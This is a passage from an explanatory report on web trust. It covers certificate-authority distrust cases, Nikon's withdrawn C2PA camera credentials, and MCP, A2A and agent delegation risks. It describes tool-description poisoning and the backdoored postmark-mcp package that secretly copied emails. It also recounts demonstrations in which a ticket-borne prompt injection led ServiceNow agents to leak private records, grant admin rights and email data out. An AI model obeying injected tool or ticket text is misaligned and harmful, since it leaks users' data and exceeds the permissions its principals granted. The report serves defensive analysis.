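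Even with these measures, a CA can sign a false certificate. The domain's owner has a way to discover it, provided that the CA logs the certificate, somebody searches the logs and somebody acts on what they find. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required the CAs in its store to log every certificate before issuing it.

### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from two CAs, Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures, unkept promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress after the CAs' public incident reports. Google did not allege that either CA had been broken into or had forged certificates. The announcement does not list the individual failures, so judging the decision requires reading the incident reports.

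Chrome applies the decision using log timestamps. If a certificate's earliest timestamp is no later than 31 July 2025, 23:59:59 UTC, Chrome accepts the certificate until it expires. If the timestamp is later, Chrome shows the visitor a full-page warning. Using the log timestamp matters because a CA writes the certificate's issue date and could backdate it, whereas the log's operator sets the timestamp.

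Under the 398-day limit then in force, a certificate issued on the last permitted day could remain valid until early September 2026. Chrome could therefore rely for another 13 months on CAs that Google had publicly called unreliable. That was defensible on Google's stated grounds, because careless compliance makes future mistakes more likely but isn't evidence that existing certificates are false. It would have been the wrong remedy for DigiNotar, where nobody could tell the genuine certificates from the forgeries. Google also kept some leverage over the departing CAs. Google's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warns that breaking the rules in the meantime could lead to earlier removal or limits on the names they could sign for.

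Mozilla was considering whether to delay the removal of an old Chunghwa root, though not beyond 1 August 2025. Its *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry was obtaining about 12,000 new certificates for government websites, in pairs from Chunghwa and another Taiwanese CA, so that the sites would stay available. When Firefox changed its settings for the old root in June, some people on social media concluded that Mozilla was gradually distrusting the company as well. Chong and Chan (2025), in *Firefox agrees trust transition for Chunghwa Telecom eCAs*, wrote that this was not entirely accurate, because the change concerned the old root. Mozilla also lists Netlock's older root for removal in April 2027, under the ordinary age limit.

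Another post on the same blog, Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), treats the decision as part of a familiar pattern. Browser makers phased out Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, in 2017 and 2018 after repeated failures in how it issued certificates. Google announced a similar cut-off for Entrust in 2024, and Microsoft (2025) followed with one that affected certificates issued after 16 April 2025.

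The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional came next, in 2026, for breaking the single-purpose rule. clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*, reported on the company's behalf that seven CAs under its root served other purposes, such as time-stamping documents, or stated no purpose. The company had twice told Google that it understood the policy and intended to comply. It accepted a cut-off of 30 September 2026, moved its website business to DigiCert, decided to ask browsers to remove the root and left 948 existing certificates to expire.

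A commenter on the report objected that a phase-out is a consequence of breaking the rule and does not repair anything. Firmaprofesional could have issued replacements for the seven CAs, moved their customers and revoked the old certificates, but it was letting the violation "time out". The company had replied that immediate revocation would interrupt services unrelated to websites. Since the seven CAs had issued no website certificates, the danger to Chrome's users was probably small. But the commenter has a good point about incentives, because a CA that is leaving anyway has little reason to take on the expense of replacing and revoking certificates.

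### Fina: logged for 18 months before anyone complained

Cloudflare runs a public resolver at the IP address 1.1.1.1, which looks up domain names for millions of devices. A device has to reach its resolver before it can look up any name, so the resolver's certificate must contain that address. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian financial agency that runs a CA, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission.

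An attacker with one of these certificates and its private key could have posed as the resolver, but only to devices that trusted Fina and whose traffic the attacker could intercept. The attacker could then have read people's lookups and sent them to wrong addresses, which would have been serious. Controlling secure web sessions would usually also have required a false certificate for each website, so Unmitigated Risk goes too far when it warns that the attacker would have gained that control. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had read or redirected lookups this way. Fina said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

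All 12 certificates were in the public logs. Fina revoked five of them within about an hour of issue and four more after about three to six weeks. The other three were still valid when a post on the forum Hacker News drew attention to them on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) described the three to a Mozilla mailing list in *Incident Report*. Within two days other readers had found more faulty Fina certificates, some for private network addresses and some for names containing spaces, which the rules forbid.

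Cloudflare should have noticed first, since it sells monitoring of these logs to other companies. Cloudflare says it didn't because its alerts ignored certificates for numeric addresses, and it had not turned alerts on for all its domains because staff had no adequate way to filter the large number they would have received. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's vulnerability programme, but staff misjudged both reports. The mailing-list post later reached the right team.

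Fina's checks failed as well. Perincic (2025), in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, counts 13 certificates, because Fina had also issued one for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle. He explains that staff were testing the live system and entered the wrong addresses. Fina's written policy had allowed such test certificates since 2019. Its periodic reviews sampled customers' certificates but not its own, and it had no working software to check certificates for errors before issuing them. Internal and external auditors had examined Fina every year, but audits give little assurance about parts of a business that nobody samples.

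The root stores for Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's products did not include Fina, so users with default settings were safe. Microsoft's root store did, as did an EU list of approved providers. The blog Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired Fina certificates, less than 0.00002% of the total. Microsoft requires CAs to provide broad value to Windows customers and the internet community, and the blog argues that Fina plainly did not. Such a small CA would probably fail Chrome's test too.

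The evidence was in the public logs partly by luck. Browsers require proof that a certificate has been logged, but most programs that contact resolvers do not, so Fina could have issued certificates that worked with those programs and never appeared in a log. An agent that fetches pages through a tool other than a browser may also lack this protection. In March 2026 Microsoft proposed bringing its programme closer to the others. *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026) lists public incident reports, separate roots for separate purposes and a ten-year limit for new roots, with an approved list of logs to come later. Fina hired a new auditor at the request of Croatia's regulator and sent the resulting letter to Microsoft in February 2026.

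### Power, delay and size

Google includes and removes roots at its "sole discretion", and few websites can do without Chrome's acceptance. Google also runs its own CA, which held 8.88% of unexpired certificates in September 2025 by Unmitigated Risk's count, so it is judging competitors. A rejected CA has no independent body to appeal to. Published rules and public incident reports do restrain Google, and CAs have sometimes changed its mind, as they did over the age limit. Companies can also keep trusting a root that Chrome has dropped by installing it on their own machines.

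Governments, rather than browser vendors, could choose which CAs to trust. The EU's revised eIDAS regulation obliges browsers to recognise certain website certificates from providers that member states have approved. Unmitigated Risk objects that this would force weak CAs on everyone, and Fina, which was on the EU list, fits that objection. But Microsoft had accepted Fina without any such obligation, so the case shows that a permissive list is dangerous whether a government or a browser vendor keeps it.

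Removal is often slow. Microsoft makes the removals it initiates only in February and August, according to its *Release Notes*. Its *February 2024 Deployment Notice* (2024) lists a Symantec-named root, by then controlled by DigiCert, among those being disabled, more than five years after Chrome finished removing its trust in Symantec. Microsoft can act faster in an emergency. It blocked the Fina certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it, while Fina did not revoke them until the next morning. Planned removals will also speed up as certificate lifetimes fall. From 2029, a certificate that stays trusted because it was issued before a cut-off date will last at most 47 days, compared with 398 days before March 2026.

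The largest CAs are the hardest to remove. According to Unmitigated Risk, the top three held about 81% of unexpired certificates, and the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, held 46.52% by itself. Size also affects lesser penalties. When DigiCert found a fault in how it had checked some domains, the rules gave it 24 hours to revoke 83,267 certificates. It took 120 hours, according to btw.media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test*, and it is still in the major root stores. A small CA with the same fault would have had far fewer customers to disrupt.

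Symantec's removal shows that being large does not fully protect a CA from being removed. Cut-off dates make such removals manageable, and automatic renewal should make it easier for a website to change CAs. Still, no browser maker has tried to remove a CA that supplies nearly half of the web's certificates. If one did, the remaining CAs would have to replace all of those certificates within a few months.

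## Signed photographs: Nikon's certificate withdrawal of 2025

A website's certificate secures a connection, so if someone saves a photograph from a news site and posts it elsewhere, the second site's certificate doesn't show where the picture came from. A signature on the photograph itself can stay with the file when it is copied. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for such signatures. Nikon added support for the standard to the Z6III, a mirrorless camera, in August 2025. Within a month, the company told users it was withdrawing every certificate it had issued for the feature because a photographer had got the camera to sign pictures it had not taken.

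### What the camera signs

The specification from C2PA calls each statement about a file an assertion. Assertions can cover the camera, the time and place, later edits and any use of AI. One of them must contain a hash of the image data. The camera computes this hash, then hashes every assertion, lists the results in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key:

h = H(image)
claim = [H(A₁), H(A₂), …, H(Aₖ)]
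signature = Sign(claim)

H is the hash function, and A₁ is the assertion that contains h. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, or Content Credential, which the camera usually stores inside the image file. The image hash excludes the part of the file that holds the manifest, because a file cannot easily contain its own hash.

Altering the image changes h. If a forger updates h in A₁ to match, A₁ no longer matches the claim, and updating the claim invalidates the signature. The forger would need a private key to make a new signature.

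That key normally belongs to a device or a program, not to the photographer. According to C2PA's explainer, the signer vouches only for assertions marked as "created". A manifest may also contain "gathered" assertions, which the signer collected from elsewhere and does not vouch for. A publisher can name a person or an organisation by adding a second signature of the kind described in the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*. The news-industry standards body IPTC lists publishers whose certificates it has verified in its *Origin Verified News Publishers List*, which has included Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

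Editing adds another party to trust. When a picture editor opens a signed photograph in software that supports the standard, the software checks the existing manifest, records the result and signs a new manifest for the edited version. The new file doesn't usually contain the original image, so a later reader can't repeat the check and has to rely on the editing software to have done it properly. If someone cropped the picture in an unsupported program along the way, the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop too.

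### How a verifier checks the file

A verifier, such as a website or program, recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the public key in the signer's certificate. It then gives the manifest one of three grades. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid one also has a correct signature, made while the certificate was in date, and the verifier has found no sign that the issuer revoked the certificate. A trusted one also has a certificate that leads back to an authority on the verifier's trust list. A stranger can therefore make their own certificate and use it to produce a manifest that is valid but not trusted.

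People keep photographs for decades, long after the certificates used to sign them expire. A camera or program can therefore obtain a time-stamp, a signed statement from a separate authority that the signature existed at a certain time. The verifier then checks whether the certificate was valid at that time, so the photograph can still pass after the certificate expires.

Users may also keep a private list of signers they know from other dealings, which the specification compares to an address book. Each entry covers only that signer, who can't issue certificates for others. The verifier's maker is not allowed to add entries beforehand. Trust therefore can't spread beyond the signers the user has chosen, which meets Christianson and Harbison's objection to trust that spreads without the truster's consent. But the user must find and approve every signer individually, so most people will depend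 on the official list.

### How the trust list admits signers

The official C2PA trust list works much like a browser's root store. It contains the certificate authorities that issue certificates to approved cameras and programs, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. A second list covers the authorities that issue time-stamps. According to C2PA (2025), the earlier list of signers was an unofficial one that the organisation maintained internally. C2PA planned to freeze that interim list on 1 January 2026, but content signed while its certificates were valid will still pass under the older rules.

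C2PA states that a manufacturer must have its product evaluated and approved before it can get a certificate from an authority on the list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* requires a legal agreement, diagrams and documentation, including how the product generates and stores keys and what protects it against misuse. The programme has two assurance levels, and the certificate records which one applies.

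The evaluation began with less outside scrutiny than browser makers demand of CAs. Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), the record of a briefing on the programme, explains that applicants would at first declare their own compliance, because auditing was complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. But even a good audit of a CA would cover only whether it issued certificates to the right products. The camera's own software must ensure that it signs only the pictures it takes, and Nikon's software failed to do so.

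### The fault in the Z6III

Nikon released the feature on 27 August 2025 in firmware version 2.00. Photographers could request a certificate through the company's online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and load it onto the camera. Nikon presented the feature as protection for people and businesses against falsified images.

Adam Horshack, a photographer who also writes software, soon got his Z6III to attach valid credentials to a picture from a second camera that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. The notice, which Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced the next day, gave no details. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, and an online verifier accepted it.

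As at DigiNotar, nobody had stolen a key. The camera held a genuine certificate, and the cryptography worked. But the assumption that a camera signs only what has come through its own sensor was false. Valid credentials showed that a particular kind of camera had signed the file, but not that the camera had photographed anything in it.

The suspension stopped new users from loading certificates. A camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. Around 19 September, Nikon told registered users by email that it would invalidate all the certificates it had loaded onto cameras between the launch and the suspension. It warned them that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid and could not serve as proof of provenance. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that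 all C2PA certificates* prints the email in full.

### Honest photographs and false ones

The withdrawal invalidated Horshack's credentials and also those of photographers who had used the feature honestly. Their pictures were as accurate as before, and a newspaper could still check them by asking for the original files or calling a witness, but the credentials no longer distinguished their work from a forgery.

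Nikon had little choice, because the Z6III had the fault from the first day of the service. When a certificate becomes unreliable on a known later date, pictures signed before then can remain valid if they have a trusted time-stamp, because the specification requires comparing the time of signing with the time of revocation. If a thief steals a camera in March, for example, pictures time-stamped in January can still be valid. The Z6III had no such earlier period, and a time-stamp would have shown when the camera signed a picture, which was never in doubt. For the withdrawal to cover pictures with trusted time-stamps, Nikon would have had to date it back to the launch.

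The withdrawal also did not stop many verifiers from accepting the false pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available tools could check for revocation but did not by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed it. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source program for reading and writing credentials, to make the check standard. According to heise online's *Photo news*, he had also shown that other test sites still accepted the falsified images. Even so, he thought Nikon had done everything it could.

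Nikon was in a weaker position than a browser maker. Microsoft could block Fina's certificates on Windows computers within hours, but Nikon had no control over the websites and programs that people use to check photographs, so its signatures were hard to cancel everywhere.

There is a reasonable privacy argument for leaving the check optional. The specification warns that an observer could learn from the query to the issuer's server which file someone is examining. A journalist with a leaked photograph might well prefer not to send that query. An agent that makes the query sends data out, however little, before it has decided whether to trust the picture.

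The camera or program can avoid the problem by fetching the issuer's answer when it signs and storing it in the manifest. If there is also a trusted time-stamp, the verifier can skip the online query. But an answer from August won't reflect a fault discovered in September. DigiNotar's revocation checks had a similar gap. Version 2.3 of the specification, published in December 2025, three months after the Nikon case, still lets the verifier decide whether to make the online query.

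Nikon promised to announce on its cloud service's website when the feature would return, but there seems to be no report that it has returned. Sony, which co-chairs C2PA, says in *Camera Authenticity Solution* that its technology can check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. This addresses the simpler trick of photographing someone else's picture. It would help against an injected file only if the camera recorded depth information that the forger couldn't also supply.

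### Signed malware

Software companies signed programs long before camera makers signed photographs, and criminals learned to obtain signatures too. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) examines malicious Windows programs with valid signatures. Some attackers had stolen private keys from honest companies. Others had obtained certificates by impersonating real companies that did not make software and so had no certificates of their own. Either way, the signature identified a victim as the program's author.

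Trust in the signer could even make such programs harder to catch, because antivirus products often skipped scanning a file's contents when they found a signature. Withdrawing a stolen certificate also raises the problem Nikon faced, since the company it was stolen from may have signed its own products with the same key. Time-stamps help if investigators can establish when the theft happened.

A false photograph misleads whoever believes it, while a malicious program acts as soon as someone runs it. Text that an agent reads can do either. If a signed page leads an agent to forward a mailbox, the harm is closer to that of a malicious program than that of a false photograph, and the agent may be less cautious because a respectable company signed the page.

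### Trusting text by its signer

Signed documents would still have advantages over a list of domains for the purchasing manager's agent. The supplier's price list could arrive by email, through a distributor or from a web archive, and the agent could check it the same way each time. If the distributor had changed a price, the check would fail. The supplier's signature would not cover a customer's review under the prices, provided the supplier signed only its own text. If the figures turned out to be fraudulent, the manager would know which certificate holder to complain about. Nikon's case shows the value of this, because the certificates identified exactly which credentials to withdraw.

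The C2PA standard added support for plain text in version 2.3, and version 2.4 defines three ways of attaching a manifest to it, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. One encodes the manifest as invisible characters at the end of the text so that it survives copying and pasting. This may work badly for agents, because people can also hide instructions in invisible characters, and software that removes them as a precaution would remove the signature too. Conversion causes a similar problem, because the hash in a signed PDF covers the file. The agent has to check it before a tool extracts the words, and then trust the tool's output.

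These methods are meant for publishing in general, not for agents, and no scheme for signing web text seems to be in wide use. An agent that accepted only signed pages would have very little to read, and one that preferred them could treat small publishers as suspect for lacking a certificate. C2PA rejects that inference in its explainer and says it does not want to create a two-tier system. The World Privacy Forum, a critic of the standard, objects that missing credentials can still count against a file. Both are probably right, since C2PA does not control how other people's software ranks what it finds.

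More signing would not solve prompt injection either. Site operators had placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and these operators could sign their own pages and pass every check. A publisher's system might also sign each page automatically, including the comments, so a stranger's instruction would carry the publisher's signature.

A signature also doesn't make a document true or current. C2PA states that it does not judge whether signed statements are true. Last year's signed price list still passes the check, and someone who wants the manager to pay the old price can send it again. The agent would have to look for a date and decide whether the document suits the present purchase. To act on an instruction in the document, it would also need a rule from the manager that gives this supplier authority over this kind of decision. Before replying, it would have to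 confirm separately that the email address belongs to the supplier, because the signature covers only the price list.

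## Delegation to tools and other agents

To answer the supplier's email, the purchasing manager's agent needs a tool that can send mail, usually one written by somebody outside the firm. The manager may have picked it from a catalogue, or the IT staff may have installed it for everyone. The agent may also pass part of the task to a second agent with its own tools. When the reply goes out, the manager is relying on programmers and companies that nobody at the firm chose, which Harbison called hidden delegation.

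### How a model picks a tool

Many of these tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A publisher offers one or more tools as an MCP server, a program that runs on the user's computer or on the publisher's. The application that contains the model, called the host, connects to the server and collects a description of each tool.

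*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps. The host puts the tool descriptions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. The model chooses a tool by its description and writes a request in a fixed format. The host then runs the tool's code, which the model never sees, and gives the model the result.

A tool description written by a stranger therefore sits among the developer's own instructions. Publishers can abuse this position in two ways, which Ye and colleagues call explicit and implicit tool poisoning. An explicitly poisoned description contains an instruction, such as to hand over a private file. An implicitly poisoned one only praises the tool, so that the model prefers it to its rivals. Two real servers, Context7 and Exa, look up programming documentation. In its tool description, Exa urged models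 to use its tool for any task involving code and promised "highest quality" results. A model could then choose Exa even when the user had asked for Context7. Exa may have meant this as ordinary advertising.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification (2025), developers should treat a publisher's claims about a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and the host must get the user's consent before running any tool. According to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce these principles itself. The rule on publishers' claims is sensible, but it doesn't explain how to decide which servers to trust. Users asked for consent may also have only the publisher's description to base their decision on.

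Publishers can add hints about a tool, for example that it only reads data. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, explains that a host should assume a tool without hints can change or destroy data and interacts with external systems. Many servers have no hints, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults. The defaults protect users when a careless publisher omits hints, but not when a dishonest one supplies false reassurances.

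### Descriptions generated from the code

Ye and colleagues propose to discard the publisher's description and generate a new one from the tool's code. Their system, TRUSTDESC, does this in three stages:

1. It finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, follows every call from there, and uses a language model to cut code that the tool can never reach. Leftover code can mislead. One charting function accepted style settings that no part of the tool ever supplied, and even a strong model concluded that users could customise the charts.
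2. It deletes the programmers' comments, shortens long names in the code and strips promotional words from them. A model then describes what remains.
3. An agent carries out small tasks to test the statements in the description, and a model judges the results. One draft claimed that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so the system removed the claim.

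Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 MCP servers, with four tasks for each tool. Using the publishers' descriptions, an agent completed 175 of the 208 tasks, or 84.1%. Using generated descriptions, it completed 87.7% on average across the four models that wrote them. The 4.3% improvement they report is relative, and the difference is 3.6 percentage points. The gain is small, but it suggests that a host can replace the publisher's descriptions with generated ones without making the agent perform worse. The publishers' descriptions were often poor. Seven of the 52 tools had no description of their inputs, and 19 had only minimal descriptions. With the cheapest commercial model, generating a description took about 26 seconds and cost $0.013.

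The evidence on security is weaker. None of the harmful or promotional wording from seven published attacks survived in the new descriptions, but the sample is small, and the group judged this by comparing the texts. When an agent had to choose between a tool and a copy without its security checks, it picked the copy 41.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from random choice.

In another test, a model played an attacker who spent 15 rounds renaming parts of a tool's code to make the tool sound better than the original. Agents chose the renamed version between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend. Ye and colleagues regard this as resilience, but an attacker could publish only the version from the best round. Some of that 67.4% may be luck, since it is the highest of 15 results.

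TRUSTDESC needs the source code, which rules out most tools that run on the publisher's own computers, and the prototype reads only Python and TypeScript. The group drew 20 servers at random and had to drop eight because they were remote or required a paid account. The method also assumes that the code is not malicious, because antivirus software and code scanners can catch malicious tools before installation, but a malicious email tool still reached users in September 2025.

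### postmark-mcp

Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies, keeps the code for an MCP server on GitHub so that AI assistants can send mail through a Postmark account. A developer with no connection to the company copied this code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address on a domain linked to the developer.

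The security company Koi discovered the change and published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Postmark describes the same backdoor and says that it had no involvement with the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, cites Google's open-source security team as saying that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16.

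Koi's account of the timing and scale is less reliable. Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate for months and then turn into malware. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The fifteen harmless versions that Koi counted therefore covered about two days, a shorter history than the version number suggested.

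Koi also estimated that 300 organisations were sending the developer a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admits that it is guessing, and it sells a product that screens such packages. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and a download is not necessarily a user. There seems to be no published count of victims or stolen messages. After Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

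Checking the publisher's identity would have helped only if users had checked whether it was Postmark, which had never put its MCP server on npm. Checking whether the publisher was a real person with a good record would have reassured them, because Koi found a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had many legitimate projects on GitHub. The same developer released the harmless versions and the malicious one, so a valid signature from that developer could have accompanied both. Users could have avoided the backdoor by approving one exact harmless version and refusing updates, but they would also have missed any security fixes.

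A list of approved destinations would probably not have stopped the copies either, because the tool was supposed to send mail through Postmark and the extra recipient was part of each message. The agent saw only that its email had been sent.

OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes another npm package that impersonated an official MCP server for databases by using a similar name. The package sent out data, including the computer's name, as soon as someone installed it.

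### The official registry

MCP's maintainers opened an official registry on 8 September 2025, a week before the developer uploaded postmark-mcp. The Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement calls the registry a "primary source of truth" for public servers and also says it holds publishers' "self-reported information". Both descriptions are accurate if "truth" here means who published a listing.

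The registry stores each server's name, description and location, for example on npm, but not its code. According to the Model Context Protocol authentication guide, a developer must prove control of a GitHub account or a domain before publishing. A GitHub user can publish only under names that contain their username. To publish under a domain's name, its owner places a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then proves possession of the matching private key. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish in its name. Previously, any member could do so and could therefore overwrite the organisation's listings.

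The Model Context Protocol registry also checks that a package belongs with its listing. For example, a container image, which is a ready-to-run bundle of software, must contain a label that matches the server's registered name.

Under these rules, the developer of postmark-mcp could not have used Postmark's domain in a listing. The missing domain would have warned anyone who looked at the name and knew Postmark's domain. The developer could still have listed the package under a personal GitHub name, because the registry does not inspect code. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry leaves scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. The protocol's moderation policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware but keep servers with security vulnerabilities. A removed listing usually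 remains readable, marked as deleted, and each marketplace decides whether to drop it.

This division of work is reasonable for a community project if someone does the scanning. But a server may pass from npm to the registry, then to a marketplace and a host, and each party can assume another has checked it.

The ownership check itself has also failed. NIST's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026) explains that the registry used to skip the label check if the site hosting a container image was refusing requests because it had received too many. A publisher could therefore link their own name to an image that somebody else controlled. For other package types, a failed response blocked publication. The maintainers have since fixed the fault. releasealert.dev's *modelcontextprotocol/registry* lists another repaired flaw, rated low in severity, involving the digital token that proves a publisher's GitHub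 identity. A token obtained for one registry also worked at other registries running the same software, although the publisher had not agreed to deal with them.

### Signed agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents assign each other tasks. Each agent publishes a card, a file that lists its address, its abilities and how to sign in. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, points out that a client reads this card before establishing any trust. Someone who substitutes a false card can redirect the client's tasks. The card's text also goes into the client model's prompt, so it can contain a prompt injection.

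Signatures can reveal the substitution. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how the publisher first puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs it. If someone later changes the address, the signature check fails. But signing and checking are both optional, and anyone can write a card and sign it with their own key, including a card that contains an injection.

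Ghumare therefore advises clients to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate to the organisation behind the key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* likewise says that clients need a policy on which signers to accept. A2A has no standard registry to help them choose. A name in MCP's registry identifies the account or domain behind a listing, and the signature on an A2A card shows that the text has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it, but in both systems the description can still be false.

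In A2A, an agent that needs a password or a person's approval pauses the task and asks for it, and the request can pass back through several agents. Pausing does not give the agent permission, and the agent must not assume that a credential supplied during one pause covers later messages. Ghumare recommends sending credentials through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read credentials sent with the task.

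The outside system that an agent contacts has a harder problem. *A2A Trust* (2026), an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, states that when one agent creates another, no current standard lets an outside system verify that the new agent is legitimate and has not gained extra powers. The proposal would give agents certificates. An earlier version of the draft acknowledges that such a certificate "establishes identity only; it carries no authorization". It also warns against certificates that let an agent certify others, because that agent could create more agents without the planned checks and every signature would still be valid. Holders of unrestricted intermediate certificates could similarly sign for any website.

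### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and share a task. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, showed that a user with few permissions could exploit this.

The user in Costello's test could create tickets but could not read other people's. Costello placed an injected instruction in one of this user's tickets, and an administrator then asked an agent to process the ticket. That agent, whose job was to read and categorise tickets, got help from a second agent that could change records, and the second agent copied private material into the user's ticket. In other tests, agents gave a user administrator rights and emailed data outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on.

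By default, these agents have the privileges of whoever started the task, here the administrator. Both agents belonged to the same team, so the second one accepted the request as part of the administrator's work. Under the rule that David C quotes, the agents' privileges would have dropped to those of the ticket's author as soon as they read the ticket, and they could not have opened the private material.

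ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the settings. Costello agreed that this was not a bug in the AI, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow's answer is partly fair, because customers can put agents in separate teams and require a person to approve sensitive actions. Costello found that the attacks worked only when tools ran without such approval. But agents deployed in the same place join one team by default, and customers often don't realise this, so they are unlikely to change the setting.

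The findings come from one researcher's demonstrations, and AppOmni reports neither a success rate nor any victims. AppOmni also had a commercial interest, because it launched a product against such attacks on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025). ServiceNow did repair a different flaw that AppOmni found that October, which let outsiders impersonate users without signing in. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of anyone exploiting it before the fix.

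### What a summary leaves out

The second ServiceNow agent did not consider the request's provenance, meaning where it had come from. Agents can lose this information even without an attack. Suppose a research agent reads the supplier's page and tells the purchasing agent, "Prices rise 6% on 1 March. Orders confirmed this week keep the old price." The first sentence comes from the price list. The second comes from a customer's review underneath, which said only that a salesman had once offered such a deal. The purchasing agent receives both as plain statements from the research agent, so it can't tell that the supplier never made the second one.

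The supplier's signature on the price list would not cover the summary, and the research agent's signature would prove only who wrote the summary. In Christianson's terms, the research agent may be honest but not competent to judge who wrote which part of the page. Under Anthropic's rule that output from subagents is only information, the purchasing agent would not obey the summary, but it would still have to decide whether to believe it.

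The research agent could attach a quotation and a link to each claim, and the purchasing agent could then reread the page. Rereading takes time and exposes a second agent to whatever strangers have written there. Developers could also attach labels that follow data through a task, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no agreed labels in spring 2026. A proposal for marking trust and sensitivity was still a draft, and the MCP group working on such labels listed as an open question whether tools' results should carry them at all.

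Even small losses add up over several hand-offs. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the price passes from the page to the research agent, from there into a summary, then to the purchasing agent and finally to the email tool. If each of these four hand-offs is sound 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four are sound is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81,

or about 81%. With ten hand-offs it would be about 60%.

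The hand-offs probably don't fail independently, since two agents that use the same model may make the same mistakes. Over four steps, though, this can't much lower the chance that every hand-off is sound. That chance is 80% if no two failures ever happen on the same errand, and 95% if the failures always happen together. Checking the output against the source could help more. The purchasing agent could compare its draft reply with the supplier's original price list before sending it, and so catch a wrong price whichever earlier step had introduced it.

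## Open redirects: from phishing links to the Claude.com case of 2026

The link in the supplier's email begins with the supplier's domain, but the supplier's server can respond with a redirect, which sends the purchasing manager's agent to another address, on any domain. An open redirect forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains, so anybody can write a link that starts at the supplier's site and ends at a site the supplier has never heard of. If the agent's software checks only where a link starts, one open redirect on an approved domain lets anybody send the agent to any site on the web.

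### How a redirect works

When a browser requests a page, the server can return a status code and a new address instead. The browser then requests the new address without asking the user. *Exploitable Redirects on the Web*, a 2008 study by Shue, Kalafut and Gupta, describes this as the most popular method of redirection. A page can also contain an instruction to reload from a different address, or a script that does the same. Both take effect only after the browser has loaded the page, so software that looks only at status codes will miss them.

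Sites have good reasons to redirect people. Pages move, and companies buy misspelled versions of their own names and forward visitors to the right one. Link shorteners such as Bitly do nothing but redirect. A site can track which outside links its readers follow by sending each click through its own server, which records the click and forwards the reader. Login systems send a visitor to a sign-in page and back. In *Phishers Bounce Lures Off Unprotected Snapchat, Amex Sites*, the email security company INKY considers advertising the main reason redirects remain so common.

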